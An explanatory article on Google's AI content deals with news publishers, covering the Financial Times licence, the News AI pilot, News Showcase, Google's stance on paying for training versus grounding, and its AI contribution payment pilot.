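# Google's AI deals with news publishers: the February 2026 promise and the Financial Times agreement

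## What did Google and the Financial Times announce in February 2026?

On 11 February 2026, at a conference for news executives in London, Google told publishers to expect more deals for the use of their journalism in its AI products. At the same event, the Financial Times (FT), the British business newspaper owned by the Japanese group Nikkei, announced it had signed one. Publishers and Google had been arguing over such payments since Google began answering searches with AI-written summaries, which draw on news articles and can leave readers with no reason to open them. Google had announced its first AI-related payments to news publishers two months earlier.

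Google co-hosted the conference, News in the Digital Age. According to FT Strategies' *News in the Digital Age 2026* (2026), the newspaper's consultancy arm ran the day with the Google News Initiative, Google's support programme for journalism, and more than 290 people attended. Sulina Connal, Google's managing director of news and books partnerships for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, helped to open it, and Jon Slade, chief executive of the FT, closed it. Both statements therefore came from business partners at a shared event, which is a reason to read their compliments with some caution. The fullest account of their words is Tobitt's (2026) *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*, published by the trade publication Press Gazette on 16 February.

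### One article's way through Google

Much of what Connal and Slade said depends on what Google does with an article after a newspaper puts it online. One example is a report on an interest-rate decision published at noon.

Google first has to find the page. There is no central register of web pages, so a program called Googlebot follows links from pages Google has already found (the newspaper's economics page, say) to new ones and downloads their text, images and video, according to Google's *How Search works*. This process is called crawling. Google then analyses the text, groups the page with near-identical copies on other sites, picks one version to represent the group and may store it in a huge database called the index. When somebody searches for news of the rate decision, Google searches the index, ranks the matching pages and shows links to them, usually with a headline and a short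 extract. Google doesn't accept payment to crawl a site more often or rank it higher.

If the searcher clicks, the newspaper gains a visit. Visits that come from links on another service, such as Google, are called referral traffic. Publishers earn part of their income from these visits because visitors see advertisements and may buy subscriptions.

Generative AI adds two more uses of the same report. One is training, in which a developer adjusts a model on large amounts of text. What the model takes from the report is spread across its numerical settings, and it can answer later questions without fetching the page again. The other is grounding, also known as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches current pages when a question comes in and bases its answer on them. Google's *Response to Financial Times letter of 18th October* (2024), addressed to a House of Lords committee,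 says the reason for grounding is that access to specific sources makes a model less likely to invent content. Grounding also supplies recent news, such as a central bank's decision at noon today, that a model trained last spring would lack. Fresh reporting therefore has a value to an AI company that an archive lacks, and a licence can cover either one without the other.

Grounded answers appear in two main places in Google Search. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries shown above or among the ordinary results. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes them as a snapshot of key information with "links to dig deeper", and warns that they may contain mistakes. AI Mode is a version of Search that answers conversationally instead of listing links. Outside Search, Google offers Gemini, which is both its family of AI models and the chatbot app built on them.

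Someone looking for the interest rate may now read it in an AI Overview without visiting the newspaper whose report Google used.

A publisher can withhold its pages from Gemini training and from grounding outside Search by adding a setting called Google-Extended to its robots.txt file, where sites leave instructions for crawlers. The setting does not stop Googlebot from crawling the site or keep articles out of AI Overviews, which Google treats as part of Search. Google states in its crawler documentation that the setting has no effect on a site's inclusion or ranking in Search.

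### What Connal promised

Connal told the conference that Google was "testing different deals and different approaches to deals", including some it had announced at the end of 2025. Connal said publishers could expect more on "a slightly more scaled approach", and that Google also planned "more focused deals that help advance the user experience".

Connal described two plans, and Press Gazette's headline included only the second. The headline also used the verb "promises", while Connal had spoken of an intention to continue. A scaled approach presumably means terms that many publishers can join without a long negotiation each, though Connal did not spell this out, and the word "slightly" keeps expectations low. Focused deals sound like agreements with chosen titles for a particular purpose, but Connal may have meant either a larger number of focused deals or deals with a tighter focus than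 the ones from December. Connal gave no number of deals, date or sum, so the publishers in the room could not have budgeted for any of it.

Taken at face value, the phrase about the user experience means that a newspaper qualifies for a deal by supplying something that improves a Google product. It is not enough that Google has already crawled and summarised its articles. Connal also asked publishers to help define "signature journalism" for an AI world. At the same conference, Ana Jakimovska, head of AI strategy at the publisher Mediahuis, used that term for highly distinctive work, as opposed to "first-line news", the high-volume output that Mediahuis is experimenting with automating. If Google meant the same thing, the focused deals would tend to go to titles with reporting that others cannot easily match. But this is a guess based on a shared term, and Connal named no criteria.

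The part of the promise about scaling is easier to check afterwards. In October 2026, Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) put the number of partner publications at 400. The pilot is the company's paid programme for testing AI features with publishers' content.

### Product changes in place of payment

In the reported remarks, Connal spoke only briefly about deals and spent longer on changes to Google's products. Connal told the audience that many of these changes "came directly from our conversations with you".

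The first example was preferred sources. A user picks news sites, and Google shows those sites more often in Top Stories, the box of news links near the top of the results page, when they have published something fresh and relevant. Google launched the feature in the United States in the summer of 2025. That December, Stein and Zaidi (2025) announced its extension to English-language users worldwide in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*. By then, people had chosen nearly 90,000 different sources. The Guardian and other titles began asking readers to select them.

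Connal's second example was that the Gemini app would highlight and prioritise links to publications the user already pays for, with AI Overviews and AI Mode to follow. The third was that Google had added more links to AI Overviews, which addressed concerns about whether readers would still see where an answer came from.

Google extended these features after the conference. On 6 May, Budaraju (2026) announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* that Google was adding subscription labels to AI Mode and AI Overviews and would place more links directly beside the sentences they support. Three weeks later, Google announced in *New ways to find your favorite sources and original content* that it was bringing preferred sources to both products and that users had chosen more than 345,000 sources.

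It is hard to tell how much this is worth to a publisher. Stein and Zaidi wrote that people who pick a preferred source click through to it twice as much on average, but they gave no method, and people who select a newspaper may well have been becoming regular readers anyway. Budaraju reported that people in early tests were "significantly more likely" to click links labelled as their subscriptions, but gave no figure. The features favour titles that readers already know or pay for, which suits the FT better than a small local site. Because the features affect only links, a publisher earns from them only if they bring extra visits.

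Connal offered less on the request to let sites opt out of AI Overviews without affecting their place in search. Connal said Google was exploring finer controls and that building them was a "huge engineering project". The next day, at a different event in London, another Google manager disputed that search referrals had fallen overall.

### What Slade disclosed

Slade had been chief executive for seven months. According to City AM's *Jon Slade*, he joined the FT in 2002 and became its chief commercial officer in 2014, so he came to the licensing question from the commercial side of the business. The FT is large for a newspaper and depends on paying readers. Tobitt (2026), in *Financial Times grows business to record revenue of £566m for 2025*, reported that around 3.5 million people paid for its content and events.

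Slade announced that Google and the FT had signed a licence bringing FT journalism "into a series of AI pilot projects". He said reaching the agreement had been "a long road" and commended Google for "being prepared to listen and act". Nobody could yet tell where the work would lead, he said, since "it is a pilot, after all". More generally, he argued that paying for the reporting behind AI products makes them more accurate for the people who use them, and he wanted to leave behind a system that rewards "facsimiles and clickbait journalism".

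He also thanked Google for recognising "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement". Other sources record some of those things. FT Strategies' *Human judgement becomes the differentiating factor*, a write-up of the same speech that leaves out the Google deal, reports Slade's insistence that partnership must include respect for editorial independence and a shared commitment to healthy information ecosystems. At an industry forum covered in Media Voices' *The FT's Jon Slade on leveraging AI*, he said that every licence the FT grants for a large language model must contain what he calls the Big Red Button. "If we can't get that, we don't do the deal," he said. If the FT dislikes what it sees, it presses the button, and the AI company loses access to the archive and has to stop showing FT material in answers.

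Slade conceded that the button has a limit, saying it "doesn't take the salt out of the soup". A publisher can cut off grounding overnight, because grounding needs access to the page each time, but what a model has already learned in training stays in the model. It is therefore important to know whether a licence permits training at all.

Slade told the same forum that he did not consider licensing content to big technology companies for training a sustainable business. He had been broadly happy with the money, but the FT wants recurring revenue, and he thought it would take "much more regulatory pressure" to get those companies to negotiate consistently. He was more hopeful about selling machine-readable access to corporate customers.

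### The FT's position before the deal

In April 2024, the FT had already become the first major UK-based news publisher to announce a content licence with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI*. The deal let ChatGPT answer questions with attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles and link to them. In OpenAI's *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), John Ridding, then the FT's chief executive, gave a strategic reason for the deal as well as a financial one. He said the FT wanted to be "inside the development loop" as people changed how they find information.

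That August the FT also agreed to license its content to ProRata, a start-up that planned to share revenue with a publisher each time the publisher's material contributed to an answer, as Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT, Atlantic, Axel Springer and Fortune get behind AI start-up*. By November the FT was taking part in a private test of the system.

The FT had licensed nothing to Google for AI, though it had been a partner in News Showcase, a scheme begun in 2020 under which Google pays publishers for curated panels in its news products. In October 2024 Stephanie Peacock, the UK media minister, told a parliamentary inquiry that the FT "has an agreement with Google". Matt Rogerson, the FT's director of global public policy, wrote to the committee's chair to correct this. Tobitt (2024) reported his argument in *News organisations are forced to accept Google AI crawlers*. He argued that search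 engines had traditionally used publishers' pages and sent readers in return, but Google was now using the pages to write answers. He added that a publisher that withdrew from Google's search crawler would become invisible on Google Search, which more than 90 per cent of the UK population uses.

Google disputed part of this. In its reply to the committee, it pointed out that Google-Extended does keep a site's pages out of grounding in the Gemini app and in Google's tools for outside developers, and that separate controls limit how much text AI Overviews and other search features can draw from a page. It also rejected the charge that the bargain had been broken, telling Press Gazette that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day.

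The FT signed fifteen months later, and its tone had changed shortly before. In Digiday's *‘The net is tightening’ on AI scraping*, Rogerson said that the FT had long-standing relationships with Google and that he would "be surprised if we weren’t in conversations with them". Roush (2026) excerpted the interview on 16 January in *How the FT is approaching AI relationships*. OpenAI was then the only maker of a consumer chatbot with an FT licence. But Rogerson had not dropped the complaint. In the same interview he called it "absolutely essential" that publishers be able to refuse particular uses of their content, and he found the data from OpenAI more useful than what Google lets publishers see.

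### What stayed secret

Neither company disclosed what Google pays, how long the licence runs, which Google products will carry FT journalism, or whether Google may train models on it. Some secrecy is normal in such deals, and OpenAI and the FT also declined to discuss the terms of theirs in 2024. But more is public about that deal than about Google's. *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (Nieman Lab, 2024) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the licence covered the FT's archive, including paywalled articles, and that OpenAI could use the archive for training.

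The FT's other licences, as Slade describes them, vary so much that they reveal little about the possible terms of a pilot with Google. Some cover much of the archive and others hardly any. Some include a live feed, sometimes with a delay, and only some let the AI company show FT material to users.

Only Press Gazette's reporting identifies the programme to which the deal belongs. Tobitt counted the FT as the latest member of the group that Google had announced in December, alongside The Guardian and The Washington Post, and wrote that those deals "are believed to involve cash payments". Slade, whom she quoted, spoke only of "AI pilot projects". Tobitt's reading is the natural one because Google was running such a pilot, so the December announcement is the best available guide to what Google wanted from the FT.

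## What is the News AI pilot, and how did Google pay publishers before it?

Google announced the News AI pilot on 10 December 2025, in the same post that extended preferred sources worldwide. In two short paragraphs, Stein and Zaidi described a commercial programme "to explore how AI can help drive more engaged audiences" and named nine partners: Der Spiegel in Germany, El País in Spain, Folha de S. Paulo in Brazil, Infobae in Argentina, Kompas in Indonesia, The Times of India, The Guardian in Britain, and The Washington Post and The Washington Examiner in the United States. The pilot also had partners that Google did not name.

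The partners were to help test two features in Google News, a news aggregator with its own website and app, separate from Google's main search engine. One was an AI-written overview of an article, shown on the partner's page within Google News "to give people more context before they click through". The other was an audio briefing. Google said both would credit the publisher and link to the article.

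The post also mentioned the Brazilian newspaper Estadão and three news agencies: Antara of Indonesia, Yonhap of South Korea and The Associated Press (AP) of the United States. These four supply real-time information to the Gemini app, but Google did not list them as members of the pilot.

Google avoided the word "licensing" for these arrangements, as Ponsford (2025) noted in *Google announces AI deals with publishers*, although OpenAI and Microsoft use it for theirs. A day earlier, the European Commission had opened a competition case over Google's use of publishers' content for AI, according to PPC Land's *Google tests AI article summaries for select publishers amid traffic concerns*. That may partly explain Google's choice of words.

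### Display rights and delivery

One sentence in the announcement describes what Google pays for as "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". That sentence covers all of Google's commercial partnerships, not just the pilot. Stein and Zaidi say these partnerships include more than 3,000 publications, platforms and content providers in over 50 countries. In a later policy statement, *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem*, Erickson used similar wording for the pilot itself, writing that Google pays its partners for "enhanced content rights and specialized delivery methods". "Content rights" is broader than "display rights" and could cover uses in which no reader sees the article, such as AI training. Google has not explained the change.

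Display rights are permission to show more of an article than a headline and a short extract. Google was already buying them in Europe, where it pays more than 5,500 publications through its Extended News Previews programme. According to Erickson, those payments cover the display of press content in Search, including in its generative AI features.

An API, or application programming interface, is an agreed way for one company's software to request data from another's. When Google crawls the newspaper's noon report on the interest-rate decision, it gets a whole web page and has to separate the article from the menus and advertisements around it. If an editor corrects a figure at 12:20, Google doesn't get the correction until the crawler next visits. With an API, the newspaper's system can supply the text at the moment of publication, with the headline, author, time and body in labelled fields,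 and can send the correction the same way. An API can also carry material that crawlers never reach, such as agency copy written for paying clients.

This matters most for grounding, which depends on fresh text. But Googlebot already crawls most newspapers' articles, so an API mainly gives Google faster and tidier copies of pages it already has. The newspaper gains a feed it can cut off without blocking Googlebot and disappearing from Search, though this helps less if Google is still free to use the crawled copies.

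Publishers once supplied article text to Google News through RSS, an older feed format, and the app displayed it directly. Google later told publishers that it would stop doing this and send readers to their web pages instead. An AI overview inside Google News partly reverses that change, because people read it on Google rather than on the publisher's site.

### Paying for panels: News Showcase

Before the pilot, Google's best-known payments to publishers came through News Showcase. Chief executive Sundar Pichai launched the scheme in October 2020 in *Our $1 billion investment in partnerships with news publishers*, with an initial $1 billion for three years and plans to continue after that.

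A Showcase panel is a small package of stories within Google News. The publisher's editors choose the stories and can add a timeline, bullet points or related articles, and a reader who taps on a story goes to the publisher's site. Google paid publishers for this editorial work. The panels appeared first in the Android app in Germany and Brazil, and nearly 200 publications in six countries had signed up by the launch. They included Der Spiegel, Folha and Infobae, which were also in the first group of the News AI pilot five years later.

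Two months after its launch, Showcase had close to 400 publications, as Cox (2020) reported in *Google News Showcase expands to help readers and publishers*. Google also began paying some partners to let Showcase users read a limited number of paywalled articles. Those users had to register with the newspaper, which could later approach them as possible subscribers. By August 2026, Showcase had 2,800 participating publications in 33 countries.

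Enders Analysis' *Google News Showcase* (2020), published six weeks after the launch, called the scheme an olive branch to publishers and regulators. The research firm thought the scheme was new, since Google had not previously paid publishers to curate content in Google News or to open paywalled articles there. But it also thought Google was using the scheme to calm a conflict with publishers and show policymakers that it would cooperate.

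The pattern of payments fits that reading. Ponsford (2026), in *The prisoner’s dilemma*, reported that Google paid most generously in Australia, where legislators were pressing it hardest. In Britain, national publishers and the larger regional groups received £1 million or more a year for a place in what Ponsford called "an obscure corner of Google News". If Google had been paying for the value of the panels, the payments should have depended more on readership than on pressure from legislators. Penrose, in *‘Renting your enemy’*, an investigation for Canada's Investigative Journalism Foundation, likewise presented the scheme's contracts, more than 2,000 in five years, as a way to avoid regulatory pressure.

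### From refusing licences to offering a pilot

Showcase did not pay publishers for the use of their content in AI, and for a while Google seemed unwilling to do so. In August 2024 Bloomberg reported that Google was privately telling publishers it had no interest in negotiating licences for their content. Marshall's *Where are Google's AI licensing deals?* describes what Google still offered, which was the old exchange where publishers let it crawl their sites for free and it sent them visitors. The one large exception was a reported $60 million deal with Reddit, the discussion site.

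Two of Bloomberg's sources said Google had broken off talks about licences for AI answers, according to The Decoder's *Google uses its search dominance to push publishers into AI overviews*. When The Decoder asked Google about the reporting, a spokesperson said it contained "some inaccuracies" but did not identify them within a week.

Marshall attributed this to bargaining power. A start-up such as Perplexity has to offer newspapers money because it cannot promise them many visits, whereas Google could, and few publishers dared to block it. Marshall thought Google was unlikely to sign a series of licences unless people's habits changed quickly.

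On 15 January 2025, AP agreed to deliver a feed of real-time information for the Gemini app. In *Google signs deal with AP to deliver up-to-date news*, AP reporter O'Brien (2025) called it Google's first such deal with a news publisher. Neither side disclosed the price, and Google declined to tell O'Brien whether Gemini would credit AP or link to its articles.

AP was an easy first partner because it makes most of its money by selling journalism to other organisations, so it loses less than a newspaper does when a chatbot answers a reader directly. Google was also a longtime customer, and its *Working with The Associated Press to provide fresh results* presented the feed as an extension of the information AP already supplied for Search features. On that view, Google was buying data from a wholesaler and had conceded nothing about the newspaper articles it crawls. AAP, Australia's national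 newswire, announced the same kind of feed for Gemini that August.

By then Google had started talking to newspapers. On 22 July 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Google in Licensing Talks With News Groups, Following AI Rivals* (2025) reported that Google planned a pilot starting with about 20 national news outlets. The figure came from one person at an outlet Google had contacted. Google said only that it was "exploring and experimenting with new types of partnerships". According to PYMNTS's *Google Wants to Recruit News Outlets for AI Licensing Project*, Bloomberg's sources tied the project to particular AI products but did not name the products. The pilot Google announced in December closely matches this description, except that Bloomberg had called it a licensing project.

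Publishers who spoke to Digiday wanted such a deal to bring meaningful revenue, clearer terms and more control. Many had in mind a flat fee plus a variable payment that would rise with use, because they doubted that a single payment would be repeated. One commercial executive said of the upfront payment, "You have to assume [it] is the last time you'll see that money."

### Buttle's argument

Google has not said why it changed its mind. David Buttle, who has worked for years on platform strategy and policy, offered an explanation five days after the launch. In the Press Gazette comment piece *Google's AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*, Buttle (2025) argued that Google was preparing for the day when it would need publishers' permission.

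The argument starts from a problem Rogerson described in 2024, that a newspaper could not block Google's crawler without disappearing from Search. Buttle expected regulators in Britain and the European Union, or the American courts, to eventually force Google to give publishers separate controls over search and AI. Google would then have to offer newspapers a reason to allow AI use, since they could refuse it and keep their search ranking.

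Buttle saw two ways for Google to do that. It could create a real marketplace, in which any publisher could set a price and earn money each time Google summarised its work in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini. Or it could attach the payment to a minor product that does little for anyone and use the contract to secure access to content for the products that matter, as Buttle thought it had done with Showcase. In that case, Google would sign the largest publishers first, so that their deals set the norm, and then add others only if it needed their content. Publishers would end up with "an arbitrary and flat fee" unrelated to how much Google used their work.

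Buttle had not seen the contracts and admitted that their details were secret. His evidence was the resemblance to Showcase and the wording of Google's post, which mentioned payment for display and delivery but not for the use of journalism in AI. He also allowed that the new features might contain "some genuine innovation", which he thought Showcase never had.

Google has rejected an idea similar to the marketplace. When a podcast host asked Nick Fox, who runs Search, about a standard licensing model for news, he said, "The short answer is no," according to Briefly's *Google's search chief rejects this strategy for licensing news content*. But Google has begun a separate trial outside news that pays websites whose content helps ground its AI answers.

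### The features so far

If Buttle is right, the features should be marginal. The first one went live almost at once. On 11 December 2025, the search consultant Glenn Gabe spotted AI overviews labelled "Story previews" on The Washington Post's page in Google News. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google News AI-Powered Article Overviews Go Live For Some Publishers* (2025) showed that each overview had a prominent link to the article and a notice that it was written by AI.

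A year later Google described three features in a new help page, which Schwartz (2026) summarised in *Google News GAI Features*:

- Story previews give an overview and key points of a partner's popular articles. They appear at the top of that partner's page in Google News, on desktop computers.
- Audio briefings are conversational summaries of the day's stories, in a tab of the Google News app where Google offers one. When a chosen story comes from a partner, the briefing can go into more depth and link to the article.
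- Multimedia article cards appear in the app's "For You" feed and combine a partner's reporting and pictures with AI-generated infographics. Google had not mentioned these in December 2025.

Readers see story previews only if they open Google News on a computer and go to a particular newspaper's page, so they were probably interested in that newspaper already. The audio briefing began as an opt-in test on Android phones in the United States, with AI voices as podcast-style hosts, according to Particle.news' *Google Pilots AI Audio Briefings in News App With New Listen Tab*. The "For You" cards look like the most visible of the three features because they reach people who were not looking for the publication. But all three are in Google News, while publishers' complaints about lost readers are mostly about Search.

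In June 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that the pilot also offered publishers promotion in the Gemini chatbot, which would be worth more to them than a box on a desktop page.

### The contracts so far

Later reporting has strengthened the evidence for Buttle's argument about access. Ponsford reported in August 2026 that Google was offering most major UK publishers confidential deals that included access to their content for training, grounding and AI Mode. Google needs none of those uses to show a story preview on a Google News page. Ponsford also understood that the contracts contained promises not to sue, which is consistent with Buttle's suspicion that Google wanted to prevent legal challenges. Two months earlier, PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* had relayed a report that publishers who refused could lose their existing fees.

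These accounts rest largely on unnamed sources, and an offer made in Britain in the summer of 2026 may differ from what El País or Kompas signed in 2025. Newtalk's *Google推AI新聞計畫 CNN等400多家媒體授權內容* (2026) relays a Reuters report on the October 2026 expansion that supports these accounts in milder language, saying that publishers grant broader rights to use their content so that Google can develop new AI features. BNN Bloomberg's *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, again described the arrangement as licensing, with publishers licensing their content for generative AI.

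Jason Kint, who heads Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, suggested to Ponsford that Google would want to combine so much in one contract to avoid setting a separate price for AI use. If a publisher receives a single sum for display, delivery, training and grounding, nobody can tell how much of it was for AI use. A separate price would give every other publisher a figure to ask for. Kint has an interest in a higher price, but the reasoning does not depend on that.

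Parts of Buttle's forecast look weaker. "Window-dressing" poorly describes a contract that names training and grounding among its terms, because a publisher that signs it knows what it is handing over, even if the public does not. Buttle also expected small publishers to be "left in the cold", but by October 2026 the pilot had grown to 400 publications, including local American newsrooms such as Oil City News. Publishers may also be less locked in than Buttle feared. One major publisher told Ponsford that it could leave with 90 days' notice, although leaving does not remove what a model has already learned, as Slade said of the FT's own licences.

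### Google's account, and the missing results

A Google spokesperson described the pilot as a product experiment to find out whether AI can spare readers "information overload" and help them choose which articles to open. When Ponsford asked whether AI deals were replacing Showcase, the spokesperson said Google was still renewing Showcase agreements. Google's description of the pilot doesn't contradict Buttle's outright, since a company can test a feature and secure access to content in the same contract, but they disagree about which of the two Google is mainly paying for.

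An overview that gives readers "more context" may persuade them to open the article, or it may tell them enough that they don't bother. Google could test its account by showing story previews to a random half of the visitors to a partner's page and only headlines to the other half, then comparing how many people click and how long they stay with the article. A newspaper could not run this test without Google's help, because Google controls the page.

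Google does not appear to have published any such result, or any figures on how many people use the previews and briefings. 石井 (2026) reported in *Google ニュース「News AI pilot program」世界400以上のメディアに拡大* that Google still described both as tests in October 2026, ten months after the launch. Similarly, two months into Showcase, Cox wrote of "strong reader engagement" and supported the claim with praise from a Brazilian magazine and a German regional newspaper group, both of which Google was paying.

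## Which uses of journalism does Google pay for, and how can a payment be calculated?

A contract that covers display, delivery, training and grounding for one sum does not show how much Google thinks each use is worth. Google has been more open about which uses it thinks it should pay for. Roxanne Carter, who leads on AI, copyright and news policy in Google's government affairs team, gave the company's fullest statement on this in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on 13 January 2026, four weeks before the London conference.

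The Communications and Digital Committee's official transcript, *Corrected oral evidence* (2026), records that Baroness Keeley, the chair, asked whether creators should receive payment or a share of revenue when AI systems use their work. Keeley told Carter that her first reply hadn't answered the question. Carter then said of paying for every piece of content used in training, "If that content is freely available on the web, then no." She said "yes, absolutely" to deals for access to archives or to material held elsewhere.

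Google will therefore pay to get hold of something it can't otherwise reach, but not to learn from a page that anyone can open.

### The case for free training

Copyright protects the way a reporter writes up an interest-rate decision, but not the rate itself or the fact that the word "rate" often follows "interest". Carter's argument depends on that difference. She told the committee that training analyses huge amounts of text to find patterns and statistical relationships between words, and that the resulting model "is not an information retrieval system" or a database. A model that has only seen the phrase "peanut butter", she said, will learn that "butter" follows "peanut" but never learn about peanut allergy. She added that more varied text guards against bias and makes the model less likely to repeat any one source.

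If that is right, a single article adds almost nothing to a model, and negotiating a licence for it could easily cost more than the article contributes. Carter said only that it is "a challenge" to put a price on every piece of content on the internet.

Five months later, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) made the same argument in legal terms. The policy paper describes training on public web data as a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from a walk through a gallery. "Transformative" comes from the American fair use doctrine, which allows some copying without permission, especially when the copy serves a new purpose. "Non-expressive" means that the copying does not show readers the author's wording. Google adds that site owners should be able to refuse training through robots.txt, and that copyright law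 should focus on outputs. Under this approach, a publisher can demand the removal of an AI answer that copies its article, however the developer trained the model.

The gallery comparison is the weakest part, because training begins with copying the works, and an art student does not take home a copy of every painting. The claim about repetition is also open to dispute. When Baroness Wheatcroft suggested that a model might still reproduce an author's work, Carter replied, "I do not think it does, actually," and credited better models and output filters. Guy Gadney, who runs the AI studio Charismatic.ai and sat beside her, said he had certainly seen outputs that infringe copyright by anyone's standards, though he agreed that the problem was worse a year earlier.

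Carter also asked Parliament for a text-and-data-mining exception, a rule that lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. Britain has one for non-commercial research, and Google wants it to cover commercial use. She thought this would "turbocharge" licensing deals, although companies seldom pay for what the law lets them take. She reasoned that Google needs to know what it is paying for, and that if training on open pages is clearly free, any payment is clearly for access. This would suit the owner of a locked archive but do little for a newspaper that publishes everything on open pages.

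Google does pay for some text that it trains on. Carter mentioned a deal with the book publisher Bloomsbury, among others, to train AI models on specific British content. But Google rejects a fee simply for training on text that it can already crawl.

### The publishers' reply

Digiday's *The Rundown*, published the same week, quoted Danielle Coffey, who heads the American trade body News/Media Alliance, calling Google's willingness to pay "mostly immaterial". She believes the law requires payment for training material whether or not Google wants to pay.

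Digiday also reported a second distinction, which applies to AI answers rather than training. According to Digiday, Google calls an answer "expressive" if it contains a brand, a link or an attribution to a source, and such an answer may require payment. An answer with none of these is "non-expressive" and requires no payment. Neither word appears in the transcript of Carter's evidence, and Google's June paper applies "non-expressive" to training. The distinction is therefore best treated as Digiday's account of Google's argument, not as a published policy.

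An unnamed publishing executive told Digiday that Google's decision to leave out a source is irrelevant to the value the company has extracted. For example, if an AI answer draws on a newspaper's report to explain why the central bank held rates but doesn't name the newspaper, the reader learns just as much, while the newspaper loses the credit as well as the visit. Charging only for named sources would also give Google a reason to stop naming them.

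This argument about value is hard to rebut, but it is weaker as a legal argument because copyright does not reward value in general. A reporter at a rival newspaper may read the FT, take the facts and write a new story without owing the FT anything. Publishers need either a court ruling that copying during training is unlawful or something Google wants badly enough to bargain for.

A commentary published by Brookings, the American think tank, argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to recognize in how they act. AI systems need a continuous supply of good human writing, so a developer that ruins the business of producing it also damages its own product. The argument is stronger for future news than for older news, which the models have already been trained on. It also applies to publishers as a group, since one newspaper that withholds its articles may barely affect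 the product.

### Archives, paywalls, feeds and longer extracts

Carter listed four kinds of material for which a market was developing: archives, specialised datasets, content kept off the open web, and content whose owner has opted out. The last item implies that a publisher can make free text worth paying for by blocking Gemini training with Google-Extended. Carter gave no example of Google paying to regain access to blocked text.

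A page on Google's AI website lists what the company buys: "closed and offline datasets", enhanced metadata, and structured real-time facts that Google uses for verification. Google says it has made hundreds of such partnerships in the past few years and gives priority to science, mathematics and material for learning. Journalism is not among these priorities, so a newspaper selling its archive competes for Google's money with the owners of textbooks and other learning material.

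Paywalled articles are a less clear case. Carter spoke only of "freely available" content, which Tobitt (2026), in *Google IP boss*, and Digiday both took to mean content outside a paywall. On that reading, the FT has much more to sell under Google's rule than a free newspaper website does, because its business depends on charging readers for its articles. But many subscription newspapers let Googlebot read the full text of paywalled articles so that Search can rank them, and Carter did not explain whether such articles count as freely available.

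API delivery belongs with access, because the publisher supplies a service as well as text. On the same AI page, Google says it is still evaluating API delivery with "a focused set of content providers". The June paper confirms that Google pays for both "access to and delivery of" non-public content, which is consistent with its purchases of feeds from news agencies.

Google pays for longer display in the News AI pilot, and it pays in the European Union because of a specific law. According to Google's *The Extended News Previews Program*, the company offers its preview licences in countries that have written Article 15 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive into national law. Article 15 gives press publishers rights over the online use of their articles, beyond links and very short extracts. Britain never adopted it, so a British newspaper has to negotiate, while a French one can have a paid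 licence for extended previews.

### How Google came to pay for grounding

Carter's best argument for training without payment is that a trained model is not an information retrieval system. That may be true, but the argument does not extend to grounding, which retrieves information to answer a question. Each answer draws on a limited number of identifiable pages, so calculating a payment does not require pricing the whole internet.

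But Google resisted paying for this use too. According to Fortune (2024), it began rolling out ads in and around AI Overviews in its American mobile app in October 2024, and a spokesperson told reporters that it would not share the revenue with the publishers it cited. Carter offered nothing on payment in January 2026. When Keeley asked whether publishers could opt out of AI Overviews, Carter said she could give no details because the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK competition regulator, was examining the matter. Digiday concluded that Google was still unwilling to treat AI Overviews as a use it should pay for.

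The first public sign of a change was a link in Google's help pages to the "AI contribution pilot", a way of paying sites. Search Engine Roundtable noted the link on 13 April in *Google Search Console Testing AI Contribution Report* (2026) and guessed that the pilot was a report on how often AI answers cite a site.

In the June paper, Google described pilots with websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers through grounding. Brooker (2026), in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*, read this as Google accepting the publishers' case. Google's own wording is more guarded. It writes that AI companies should recognise the wishes of rights holders, and that it is "exploring" new models. On the same page, Google defends training on content without payment. The two positions are compatible, because Google can pay to look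 up a page without conceding that it owed anything for training on it.

### The AI contribution pilot

In *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, published on 14 September, Davies and Guaglione (2026) described how the scheme worked. Google confirmed to them that it was an early-stage pilot to learn how best to reward high-quality content. It is separate from the News AI pilot and runs through Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. It has spread well beyond news publishers.

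A publisher that joins accepts terms and can leave at any time. It gets an extra panel in Search Console that shows a monthly earnings figure and some history. The earnings come from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app.

Digiday obtained Google's help text for participants, and *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces part of it. The text limits payment to content that "contributes significantly" while the system is generating the answer. In the earlier example of the question about the interest rate, the system retrieves several pages and passes text from them to the model, which writes an answer. Google may then check the answer against other pages and attach links. A newspaper can earn money if its report shaped the writing of the answer, but it earns nothing if its report only confirmed the figure or was linked afterwards.

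Rijo (2026) points out in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000* that this rule separates payment from visibility, so it is wrong to call the scheme payment for citations. A publisher might also earn money from an answer that never names it, because nothing in the published help text requires the answer to link to a contributing page. If Google applies the rule as written, it has accepted, for grounding, the unnamed executive's argument to Digiday in January that a source's value does not depend on whether anyone credits it.

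The rule also seems inconsistent with Google's other purchases. Google buys structured facts from data partners for verification, but a web page used to verify an answer in the contribution pilot earns nothing.

The sums came out on 29 September. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* drew on people familiar with the tests, and Schwartz (2026), in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue*, quoted its main figures:

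- One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, a larger slice of its revenue than others get.
- Another, which joined a few months before the report, had earned about $50,000 to $60,000 and did not consider it much.
- Smaller sites had earned less than $1,000 over several months.

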